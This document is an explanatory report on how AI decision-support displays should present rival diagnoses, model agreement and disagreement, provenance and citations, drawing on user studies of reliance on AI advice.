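| Evidence | New infection | Failing heart | Old scar and a clot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathlessness | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Slight fever | Fits | Counts against | Fits |
| Shadow in one lung only | Fits | Counts against | Fits |
| No shadow on the image from two years ago | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Not yet checked | Blood tests for infection | Swollen legs, heart ultrasound | A more recent image, a scan of the lung arteries |

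Breathlessness brought her to the hospital, but it doesn't help the doctor choose between the three accounts. The older image doesn't help either, because two years is long enough for an infection to heal and leave a scar. Only the fever and the one-sided shadow distinguish between the accounts, and both are evidence against the one that blames her heart. The last row may be the most useful because it lists what the doctor could do next.

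The table also shows two weaknesses of counting inconsistencies. The count ignores how likely each account was to begin with, so infection and the clot tie at zero even though infection is much more common. It also favors vague accounts such as the third, which predicts so little about the image that the image can hardly contradict it.

Showing rival accounts in three columns of equal width can create false balance, because it makes them look equally plausible. A designer can reduce the problem by printing a probability above each column where a reliable one exists, and by labelling an account "rare but dangerous" where that is the only reason for including it.

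Replacing "fits" and "counts against" with numbers addresses the counting problem. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use the weight of evidence, which compares how often a finding *x* occurs when hypothesis *h* is true with how often it occurs otherwise:

weight of evidence = log [ P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose that 60% of patients with oedema have swollen legs, compared with 10% of patients with any of the other diagnoses, a ratio of 6. The software gave oedema a probability of 25%, or odds of one to three. If the doctor finds swollen legs, multiplying those odds by 6 gives two to one. The probability of oedema therefore rises to 67%, while that of pneumonia falls from 60% to 27%.

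The weights of several findings can be added if the findings are independent once the diagnosis is known. Fever and a high white-cell count are not independent in this way, because both are responses to the same infection, so adding their weights would count some of the evidence twice. The doctor may also know that a finding is irrelevant. Le and colleagues give the example of dense hair in a photograph of a skin lesion, which a model might treat as strong evidence. They suggest multiplying each weight by an importance score that the doctor chooses, which would be zero for the hair.

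Experiments on Heuer's method have not been very encouraging. It is mainly meant to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Lehner and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, tested it on professionals, half of whom had worked in intelligence analysis. It reduced the bias only among those who had not. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. Those who had learned it did not follow all the steps, and the evidence that it reduced their bias was mixed. The researchers thought it might even make judgements less consistent and less accurate.

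If an LLM fills in the table, the doctor also has to worry about where the arguments come from. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its decision. An LLM asked for evidence of heart failure will usually write some, and fluent writing could make a weak account look as strong as a good one. Short entries that the doctor can check against the image or the patient's record are safer.

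### Evidence instead of a recommendation

A more radical proposal is to leave out the recommendation. Most explainable AI gives an answer and then explains why it is right, which *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls "recommend and defend". The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed an alternative called evaluative AI in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The software helps filter out unlikely options or suggest new ones. The user then chooses a hypothesis to examine, and the software supplies the evidence for and against it, without necessarily recommending anything.

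A doctor who suspected heart failure could start with that diagnosis and would see that the one-sided shadow counts against it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for images and demonstrates it by showing evidence for and against different skin-cancer diagnoses. The chest software could use a similar layout and mark the relevant part of the image for each piece of evidence.

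Le and colleagues tested the idea with 302 members of the public, who estimated whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about six of them. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence without the answer, so they had to guess which price it referred to. A third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but not the model's answer.

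| | Answer with evidence | Evidence only, answer hidden | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Agreed with the model when it was right | 82% | 59% | 76% |
| Gap | 8 points | 5 points | 22 points |
| Average time for the task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Hiding the answer made people agree with the model less often, whether it was right or wrong. Showing the evidence for every price was more useful because it reduced agreement with wrong answers much more than agreement with right ones. People still agreed with just over half of the wrong answers, down from about three-quarters. They also estimated probabilities better and took no longer.

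Whether a hospital would benefit from such a display depends on how often its software is wrong. Showing the evidence for all three prices reduced agreement with the model's wrong answers by 21 percentage points and with its right answers by 7. If everyone who avoided a wrong answer then chose the right one, the display would improve accuracy only when the model is wrong more than about 24% of the time. The real threshold is higher, because someone who avoids one wrong price can pick another. But if following a wrong answer does three times as much harm as missing a right one, by the same calculation the display would reduce harm when the model is wrong more than about 10% of the time.

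Le and colleagues also asked 95 other people to explain their choices. Some noticed that the evidence for two prices was almost equally strong, which a single answer would have hidden from them. For one house, however, all the evidence about a medium price supported it, and there was strong evidence against a high price. Everyone chose medium, but the price was high. Showing competing evidence does not protect users when the evidence is misleading, and it may make them feel that they reached the wrong answer themselves.

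Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. In his preregistered experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age, education and part-time work. They could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. He measured accuracy with Brier scores, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

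| Display | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

Evaluative AI ranked last in accuracy, but the differences were not statistically significant, so this may be due to chance. Still, there was no evidence that it helped, and people took about ten seconds longer per estimate with it than with no help or with only a recommendation.

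Several things could explain why the two experiments disagree. Kornowicz put the evidence behind two buttons, and only 57 of the 91 people in that group opened both sides every time. Le's participants also had three prices to compare, while Kornowicz's had only two possible answers, where evidence against one is automatically evidence for the other. Finally, Kornowicz's model got 15 of the 20 individuals in his sample right. That 25% error rate is close to the threshold in Le's results, so there was probably little accuracy to gain.

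Kornowicz found another sign that help can replace thought. When participants described how they had decided, those without help mentioned an average of 3.1 personal characteristics, compared with 1.6 in the evaluative group. He suggests that people with any kind of AI support may have let it do some of the thinking. (They may also have had less to say about the characteristics because they were describing the AI.)

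Miller intended the approach for rare, high-stakes decisions, but neither experiment tested it with professionals. For now, the results support showing the evidence for each interpretation from the start, at least when there are three or more, instead of waiting for a busy doctor to ask for it.

### Diagnosis lists from language models

Trials with clinicians have mostly tested LLMs as a general aid, so they provide less evidence about layout. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, McDuff and colleagues (2025) gave 20 clinicians a total of 302 difficult cases from a medical journal. The clinicians first listed possible diagnoses without assistance, then revised their lists using either search engines and standard references or those resources plus an LLM designed for diagnosis.

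Clinicians included the right diagnosis in their top ten in about a third of cases without help, 44% with search and 52% with the LLM. The LLM's own top ten contained it in 59% of cases, so a doctor who treated that list as complete would have missed the right diagnosis in the other 41%. Clinicians with the LLM did worse than the LLM alone, which suggests that they sometimes left out a correct diagnosis that was on its list.

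A list scores well on this measure if it contains the right diagnosis anywhere, but a doctor eventually has to choose a treatment. Journals also tend to publish unusual cases, where a longer list is more likely to help than with a typical patient who has a cough.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024) used a task closer to evaluative AI. Fifty physicians read written cases and named possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, and the next steps. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those using their usual resources, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. Giving doctors a chatbot that can argue for and against each diagnosis is evidently not enough to make them use it well.

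Neither main result separates cases where the LLM was right from cases where it was wrong. The physicians may have missed good suggestions, rejected bad ones or both, so the trials can't show whether listing alternatives improves scrutiny.

### Answers that contradict each other

Most products show only one LLM answer to a question, because a model that gives different answers may seem defective. In *One vs. Many*, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people one or more passages that an LLM had written in reply to the same question. Inconsistencies between the passages lowered people's opinion of the AI's abilities but improved their understanding of the information. The benefit was clearest for people who read two passages and weaker for those who read three.

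Contradictions within a single answer can also help people avoid relying on wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) first reports a think-aloud study of people using ChatGPT to answer factual questions. One participant trusted it less because it answered simple questions inconsistently. In the controlled experiment that followed, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and the effect might differ with others.

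For the chest patient, this is a reason to show where an LLM's runs disagree. If three runs describe the shadow as new and two describe it as old, the display could show one account of each and state the disagreement in a sentence. The doctor would then know what to look for in her earlier images. But agreement between runs should not reassure him, because the software could misread the chest of the patient with the curved spine the same way every time.

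## How to show whether models and data sources agree

Suppose the chest software includes one model that analyses the image and favours pneumonia, and another that analyses the patient's blood tests and favours heart failure. The display can combine the two outputs into one, show them separately, or do both.

Combining outputs usually gives a more accurate answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) mentions earlier research in which averaging or majority voting usually beat people's own choices among several opinions. But a combined output hides the conflict from a doctor who could settle it by ordering a heart ultrasound. It can also hide how little one type of data contributed. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that networks trained on several types of data often rely on whichever type is easiest to learn from. For example,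 some models answer questions about a picture while making little use of it.

### When agreement is evidence

Suppose two models each choose between pneumonia and heart failure, and each is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the second model is equally likely to be wrong whether the first is right or wrong. Both are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both are wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. On average, they agree on 68 of every 100 patients and are correct for 64 of those, so an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time.

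If the models always err together, they never disagree. Both are right with probability 0.80 and both are wrong with probability 0.20, so their shared answer is no more likely to be right than one model's answer alone.

Most pairs of models fall in between. If both are wrong with probability *q*, both are right with probability 0.6 + *q*, and an answer they agree on is right with probability (0.6 + *q*) / (0.6 + 2*q*).

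| How often the second model is wrong when the first is | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 64% | 4% | 32% | 94% |
| 60% | 72% | 12% | 16% | 86% |
| 100% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 80% |

When two equally accurate models disagree on a choice between two options, each is right in half of those cases, however correlated their errors are. A doctor who sees a conflict should therefore lower his confidence in either model's answer from 80% to 50%, which is a bigger change than agreement justifies anywhere in the table.

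Models make mistakes on the same cases when they learned from the same data or receive the same faulty input. If two image models were both trained on few images of severely curved spines, both may wrongly report pneumonia in a patient with one. A blurred image would also affect both.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer, and that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Buying a second model from another supplier therefore doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent of the first's.

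Models can agree on a wrong answer, and taking a majority vote doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Comparing models' answers with human labels can reveal the same problem. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three language models classified students' difficulties in maths tutoring sessions and agreed with each other considerably more than any of them did with the human reference labels.

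Unanimous answers are least reliable on hard questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) generated eight candidate answers to each medical exam question. On three benchmarks, all eight agreed on 55% to 59% of the questions, and 13% to 22% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a much harder benchmark, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Adding runs can make a majority vote less accurate when the most common answer is wrong. For example, if a model gives the right answer in 30% of its runs and one particular wrong answer in 50%, extra runs make the wrong answer more likely to win. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites research in which majority voting on hard questions was less accurate than a single run.

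### What people do when they see agreement

Mishra and colleagues tested whether showing separate assessments helps people judge a combined one. Their preregistered experiment included 240 people in Germany and Austria, all with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars. Participants decided whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. They saw photographs, technical specifications and advice from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. Three automotive experts had determined the correct answers.

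The researchers queried the model three times for each car, once with the photographs, once with the specifications and once with both. Every query included the price. Every participant saw the combined advice. Half also saw the two separate assessments, and half of each group saw written explanations, which made four groups of 60.

The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time, both when the photo and specification assessments agreed and when they disagreed. Agreement therefore did not indicate whether the advice was right.

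| Display | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Gap | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined advice | 67.8% | 56.3% | 11.5 points | 61.8% |
| Combined and separate | 72.1% | 63.8% | 8.3 points | 63.1% |
| Combined, with explanation | 71.8% | 60.0% | 11.8 points | 63.9% |
| Combined and separate, with explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points | 66.9% |

Counting only correct decisions would favor the last display, even though the gap between the two acceptance rates, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, hardly improved. People made more correct decisions mainly because they accepted more advice from a model that was more accurate than they were. Every group would have done better by accepting all the advice, which would have made 75% of their decisions correct.

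Averaged over both explanation conditions, showing the separate assessments raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7% and lowered the share of errors that people caught from 41.9% to 35.8%. Both changes were statistically significant, but the overall gain of 2.2 percentage points in correct decisions was not. Explanations significantly increased correct decisions on the preregistered one-sided test but did not detectably change the share of errors caught.

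The whole effect of the separate assessments came from the cars on which they agreed:

| | Accepted right advice | Caught wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments agreed, hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Assessments agreed, shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Assessments disagreed, hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Assessments disagreed, shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

The researchers had predicted the reverse, that the display would help most when it revealed a conflict. For every 100 cars on which the assessments agreed, showing the assessments led people to accept about seven more right answers and three more wrong ones. At those rates, the display does net harm if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 2.2 times as bad as rejecting a right one, as it is in many medical decisions.

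The participants had good reason to trust agreement. Agreement between two sources is usually evidence that they are right, and nobody told the participants that these two assessments came from the same model or that their agreement was uninformative. They also got no feedback, so they couldn't find out. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have used disagreement if it had predicted errors, as it may in real systems.

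The display also gave participants little help when the assessments conflicted. The photo explanation covered only visible condition, the specification explanation covered only technical data, and the researchers did not allow the combined explanation to use language that would reveal a disagreement. Participants may have seen the combined advice as a third vote, so that a conflict looked like two against one and agreement like three against none. The findings are also limited because the participants were not professionals, only eight cars in each half came with wrong advice, and the researchers did not record whether participants looked at the separate assessments.

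Unanimity had a similar effect in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiments. They gave 260 people in Japan advice from one, three or five AI advisers on 50 cases each. The cases were about someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Each adviser was a decision tree with 70% accuracy and a written explanation. Participants answered first. With three advisers, those who disagreed with the majority then switched to it at these average rates:

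| Task | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Two to one and right | Two to one and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

People switched much more often when the advisers were unanimous. But for any given split of votes, they were about as likely to switch to a wrong majority as to a right one. (Each person saw few unanimous errors, so the small differences between columns may be noise.)

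Following unanimous advisers was still a reasonable strategy in this experiment, because the trees varied enough that their agreement was informative. People were more accurate with three advisers than with one on income (74% against 71%) and dating (68% against 64%). The number of advisers made no significant difference on reoffending.

Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. If the trees' errors had been independent, a majority vote of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority vote of five 84%. But the trees learned from the same 500 cases, so the real gain from adding more was probably smaller. Each extra adviser also gave people more to read.

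### What a dissenting opinion does

In the car experiment, two parts of one system conflicted. A second adviser who contradicts the first has a much stronger effect, though not always a useful one.

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three preregistered experiments in which people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was correct on 15 of them. In the first experiment, some of the 428 participants also saw a second opinion on every review, taken from workers who had judged the reviews without seeing the AI's answers.

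Second opinions made people accept fewer of the AI's wrong answers, but also fewer of its right ones. When the second opinions came from the peers who agreed with the AI most often, acceptance of wrong answers fell by about 12 percentage points and acceptance of right answers by about 6. Accuracy didn't change significantly. At those rates, a second opinion on every case improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a third of the time.

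People seem to have given disagreement too much weight. The high-agreement peers agreed with the AI on 82% of the reviews it got right and 60% of those it got wrong, so when one of them disagreed with the AI, it was still right 57% of the time. The peers who agreed with the AI least were right about only 42% of the reviews, which is worse than chance, yet their opinions reduced reliance on the AI the most.

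The second experiment, with 516 people, labelled the same opinions as coming from either a person or another AI. The label made no significant difference. In two of the four groups that saw second opinions, accuracy was significantly lower than with the AI alone.

Agreement did not make people rely on the AI more in the first experiment, unlike in the car experiment. One possible reason is that participants barely read the reviews. Each was 280 to 300 words long, and the median participant finished all 20 in under three minutes, which works out at more than 1,900 words a minute. Someone skimming at that speed might treat any disagreement as a reason to distrust the AI in general. (A doctor at the end of a shift might do the same, so the result isn't worthless.)

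Second opinions reduced acceptance of the AI's answers more selectively when people had to ask for them. The third experiment divided 336 people into three groups, two of which could click a button to see a second opinion. Only about a third of the people in those two groups ever did. Lu and colleagues matched the 31 who had asked for opinions from high-agreement peers with similar people who could not ask. Those who asked accepted 47% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 61% for their matches, and did not reject significantly more right ones. Asking for opinions from low-agreement peers reduced acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

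This is the best evidence for selective use of a second opinion, but it is weak. The analysis was exploratory, the participants were self-selected, and they asked for a second opinion only slightly more often when the AI was wrong (51%) than when it was right (47%). When Lu and colleagues included everyone who had the button, whether or not they used it, people again rejected more right answers.

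When models disagree, showing the dissenting model's reasons may help users reject wrong answers. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) asked 178 people to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones, using an AI that highlighted the words supporting its answer. People who also saw a second model's opposite answer, with its own highlighted words, accepted significantly fewer of the AI's errors than people who saw only the first model's answer and highlights. They also accepted fewer than people who saw one model's evidence both for and against its answer, so the opposing answer seems to matter as well as the extra evidence.

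The researchers report that accuracy did not fall significantly, but it did not rise either, so people probably rejected about one more right answer for every extra error they caught. That trade is worthwhile only where missing an error does more harm than rejecting a right answer. The researchers also picked only reviews on which the two models disagreed, 20 in total. In normal use the models disagreed on about 10% of reviews, and people might react differently when disagreement is rare.

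The size of the minority also matters. In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, people followed the majority less often when one of five advisers disagreed than when all five agreed, and the difference was statistically significant in the reoffending and dating tasks. Even with one adviser disagreeing, people were more accurate after the advice than before it. When the advisers split three to two, people became less confident and no more accurate. The near-even split correctly showed that the advice was uncertain, but it gave people no other information to help them decide.

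### Several forecasts on one chart

A designer can draw each numerical forecast as its own line. For example, a hospital might plot four forecasts of how many beds it will need next week. *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter* (2026), which studies climate forecasts, calls such charts multiple forecast visualizations and notes that the forecasts in a set may rest on different data, assumptions or methods. An average with a shaded band would hide those differences.

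*Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) reports earlier research in which people trusted summary displays, such as a band, more than charts that show several forecasts as separate lines. It also notes that readers of separate lines have to work out the most likely outcome themselves, while readers of a summary can wrongly conclude that the outcome is certain. Higher trust is therefore a poor reason to choose the summary.

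Separate forecast lines, like a panel of advisers, can make related sources look independent. If three of four bed forecasts come from versions of one model, they will lie close together and the fourth will look like an outlier, although the chart has only two independent sources. *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter* examines line width and opacity as ways to mark differences between forecasts. A designer could use them to give the three related lines the visual weight of one, or draw one line for each independent source. If all four forecasts assume a mild flu season, the real number could fall outside every line, so the chart should state any assumption they share.

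### Choosing what to show

Mishra and colleagues suggest three responses to their results, none of which they tested:

- show the separate assessments only when they conflict;
- state what a disagreement means for the system's reliability;
- explain the conflict itself instead of giving each assessment's separate case.

Showing only conflicts would avoid the extra persuasion from visible agreement, at least at first. But users who learned how the display worked would realise that no conflict notice meant agreement, and might find that reassuring too. Showing conflicts also can't be enough by itself, since it made no difference in the experiment.

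A hospital can use past patients with known diagnoses to calculate how often the software is right when its models agree and when they disagree. Suppose the image and blood-test models agreed for 800 of 1,000 patients, and the combined output was right for 720 of them (90%). For the other 200, it was right for 110 (55%). When the models disagree, the screen could show this message: "The image and blood tests point to different diagnoses. In past cases like this, the software was right for 55 of 100 patients." The hospital doesn't need to know how correlated the models' errors are, because the counts already include the effect of any correlation.

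If the two percentages were nearly equal, as they were by design in the car experiment, the hospital should leave agreement off the screen, because showing it would persuade the doctor without informing him.

For the third, the display should name the finding behind each side and a way to choose between them: "The shadow in one lung suggests infection. The blood tests suggest a failing heart. A heart ultrasound could settle it." It should not show the combined answer beside them as if it were a third source. Separate outputs are more useful when the doctor can check one of them than when he can only count them.

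The display should also show what the sources share. "Two models agree" is misleading if both learned from the same scans. "Both models learned from the same scans, so they may make the same mistakes" is more accurate, but it may not be enough. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), cited by Mishra and colleagues, found that people took agreement as extra confirmation even when the sources depended on each other, and that telling people to ignore the overlap did not stop this. Grouping related models and showing one result for the group is safer. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that someone could run many copies of an AI to create an artificial majority. A designer could also do this by accident.

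Software can also test a consensus before showing it. *Unanimously Wrong* retrieved evidence against each unanimous answer and asked the question again. Between 14% and 27% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 3% to 6% of the right ones. Telling the model to play devil's advocate, without new evidence, changed none of them. Most wrong answers stayed the same even with new evidence, so an unchanged answer offers little reassurance, but a changed one is a good reason to send the case to a person.

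For high-stakes cases, a human reader is often the most independent source available, provided they haven't seen the software's answer. A radiologist who has seen "pneumonia, 94%" may repeat the software's error for the patient with the curved spine, so the hospital should send the image alone and compare the radiologist's reading with the software's afterwards.

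## How to show provenance, and whether users check it

Two models trained on the same scans can look like independent sources. A doctor can discover the overlap only if someone recorded which scans each model was trained on and the display gives access to that record. The same conditions apply to finding out how old the comparison image is, or that an average replaced a missing temperature.

Recording provenance is mostly an engineering problem, and a standard for it has existed since 2013. Getting people to use the record is harder. Most people who see a source don't open it, and an unopened source may still make the answer more convincing.

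### What to record for each output

| Record | For the chest patient | What someone could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Input data, with origin, time and quality | Today's image and its sharpness; a comparison image from two years ago | Retake the image or look for a newer one |
| Transformations | Software replaced a missing temperature with an average | Take her temperature |
| Retrieved sources | The hospital's pneumonia guideline, with its date | Check for a newer edition |
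| Model version | Version 4.2 | Find other affected patients if the version turns out to be faulty |
| Known limits of the training data | Few patients with severely curved spines | Ask a radiologist |

The software should save this record when it produces the output, because the hospital may later update the model or a nurse may enter a real temperature. Rerunning the case could then give a different answer, and no one could tell what the doctor had seen.

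The record can also cover what happens after the output. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a chain that runs from the source data through the recommendation to the decision, the action and its effect. For the chest patient, the record would also include whether the doctor gave antibiotics and what a later heart ultrasound found. The hospital needs that information to calculate how often the software was right in similar cases.

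### Tracing an output with PROV

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV in 2013 so that different programs could exchange provenance records. The standard has three basic categories:

- An entity is a thing, such as an image, a patient record or a diagnosis.
- An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. Taking an X-ray is an activity.
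- An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

Standard relations connect the three. A record can state, for example, that an activity used an entity, that an entity came from an activity, or that one entity derives from another. Four activities are enough for a simple trace of "pneumonia, 60%":

| Activity | Entities it used | Entity it produced | Agent |
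|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the X-ray | – | Today's image | Radiographer |
| Filling gaps in the record | Patient record with no temperature | Record with an average temperature | Data-cleaning program |
| Comparing images | Today's image, image from two years ago | Finding that the shadow is new | Chest software |
| Classifying | Today's image, the finding, the completed record, model version 4.2 | "Pneumonia, 60%" | Chest software |

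A doctor who doubts the diagnosis can follow the trace back from the classification to the finding that the shadow is new, and from there to an image from two years ago. If the hospital learns that version 4.2 misreads images from one scanner, it can follow the trace forwards to list every diagnosis that depended on both that version and that scanner.

The model is an entity in this trace because a training activity produced it from a set of scans. The hospital can therefore also find out whether a second model was trained on the same scans.

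PROV can store the date of the comparison image, but it has no standard field for how sharp an image is or how well the training data covered a group of patients, so developers have to add those fields themselves. More importantly, a trace like this one shows that the software used an input, but not how much the input affected the result. The comparison image might have raised the estimated probability of pneumonia from 20% to 60%, or it might have made no difference. A developer could find out by running the model again without that image and showing the doctor both results.

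A full trace could contain hundreds of steps. That detail is useful for an auditor, but an emergency doctor needs only the two or three items that could change what they do next.

### What a citation can mean

Now suppose an LLM summarises the case and writes "Start antibiotics within an hour", with a link to the hospital's guideline.

The software may have retrieved the guideline first and given it to the LLM with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Even then, the answer may have come from the LLM's training.

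The software may have produced the answer first and then searched for a matching page to cite. For an experiment in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) sent each finished ChatGPT answer to a web search and attached the top results as citations. A page found this way may well confirm the answer, but the answer didn't come from it.

The doctor needs a passage that supports the claim, and neither method guarantees one. For example, the guideline might recommend antibiotics within an hour only for patients in septic shock. If the LLM left out that condition, the advice could be wrong for this patient even though the software retrieved the right document and linked to it correctly.

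Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, measured how well citations support AI answers in two ways. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement beside them. For example, if six of an answer's ten statements are fully supported, and six of its eight citations support their statements, recall is 60% and precision is 75%. Across four AI search engines, average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%. Answers that people found more useful tended to have less accurate citations. These systems are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems, but a hospital could apply the same measures to its own software.

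In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) rated 1,517 references from nine chat systems for currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. These are sensible criteria for judging a web page, but a recent, authoritative page on the right topic can score well on them without supporting the sentence that cites it.

### How often people look

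Ding and colleagues had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one per answer and some saw five. For some of those who saw citations, the researchers replaced the links with random ones from other people's questions.

Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 83 (42%) checked at least one. A check meant only moving the mouse over a citation number, which displayed the web address, so the experiment doesn't show how many people read a source. Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about 10%. The 83 who checked any did so for about two answers in ten.

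More people checked at least once when they saw five citations (58%) than when they saw one (25%). The longer list may have made them more curious. But five citation numbers also take up more of the screen than one, so the cursor is more likely to cross one by accident.

Ouyang and Narechania found similarly low rates in July 2025, when they asked 12 undergraduates to use the nine chat systems and judge whether the answers were accurate. The rates were highest on ChatGPT, where students hovered over about 22% of the references and clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references.

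Twelve students are too few to compare nine products. They also had little reason to check, since accepting a wrong explanation of why leaves change colour had no bad consequences. Doctors have more reason to check but less time, so they could check more or less often than the students did.

### Trust in sources that nobody opened

Low checking rates matter because citations can raise trust even when people don't open them. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Both increases over no citations were small but statistically significant, while the difference between one and five was not significant. Participants shown a single link usually didn't even look at its address.

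Ding and colleagues state in their abstract that random citations also raised trust, but the evidence for this is weak. In a model that adjusted for participants' backgrounds, citations added 0.394 points and randomness subtracted 0.268, which leaves answers with random citations about 0.13 points above answers with none. They don't report whether that difference was significant. Their only direct comparison used answers whose random citations people had checked, and average trust in these was 7.55, not significantly different from 7.73.

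Participants trusted random citations less than relevant ones, but those who checked a random citation did not trust the chatbot significantly less on later questions. This is strange because a reader who catches a human author citing an irrelevant page would probably be suspicious of the next citation.

Participants who checked citations tended to trust the answers less. They may have checked because they already had doubts, or what they saw may have lowered their trust. The more serious limitation is that the researchers did not measure whether the answers were right, so the experiment does not show whether citations led people to accept more errors.

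Readers can reasonably trust a cited answer more even if they don't open the source, because a human author who gives sources makes mistakes easier to find and so has a reason to be careful. This reasoning fails when software attaches links automatically or when every reader assumes that somebody else has checked.

Listing sources may sometimes help even when users don't open them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier question-answering experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the LLM listed sources, although they clicked on one only 22–28% of the time. Warren and colleagues suggest that the sources' credibility may have mattered more than their content. The people who did click could also explain some of the effect. The experimenters had checked that the sources were correct, which a hospital can't do for every link its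 software produces.

### A badge that says "verified"

Some designers try to save people from checking claims themselves by having software do it and display the result. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a sidebar that showed how many of a text's claims the software had verified, such as "5/5", and named some sources. Each of 81 participants read three short texts, on silk, matcha and quantum computing, and rated how factual they were from 0 to 10. Some texts were true and others were fluent fabrications, one of which included an emperor from an invented dynasty.

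| Display | True texts | Fabricated texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 5.78 | 6.28 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" label | 6.70 | 5.04 | 1.66 |
| Claims verified | 8.08 | 3.93 | 4.15 |

People couldn't tell the true texts from the fabrications without a signal. The sidebar produced a gap of more than four points between the two, by far the largest effect of any provenance display covered here.

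But the sidebar was always right, because the researchers set it by hand. They wanted to know whether people would use a correct signal, and people did. The experiment doesn't test what happens when the signal is wrong. Compared with no signal, the sidebar raised ratings of true texts by 2.3 points and lowered ratings of fabrications by about the same amount, so a wrong "5/5" might well persuade people that a fabrication is true. (The researchers also tested the sidebar on only one fabricated text, the one about matcha, so some of the effect could come from the topic.)

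Zhang and colleagues also built a score that software could calculate automatically. It splits a text into claims, searches the web for each one and gives every source *s* found for a claim *c* a weight:

*w*(*s*, *c*) = reputation × match³

Reputation is 1.0 for trusted sites such as government pages and Wikipedia, 0.1 for sites such as Reddit, and 0.5 for everything else. Match is the share of the claim's capitalised words that appear in the search result. The overall score is then:

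*D* = (1 − *P*) × tanh[ (1/5) × Σ over claims (Σ over sources *w*)^1.2 ]

*P* measures how often the model contradicts itself when asked the same question five times, and tanh keeps the score below 1.

The researchers tested the score on 200 answers, 41 of which another model judged wrong. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one would have the higher score about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The web evidence alone did slightly worse than chance (47%), while the check for self-contradiction alone did better than the full score (60%).

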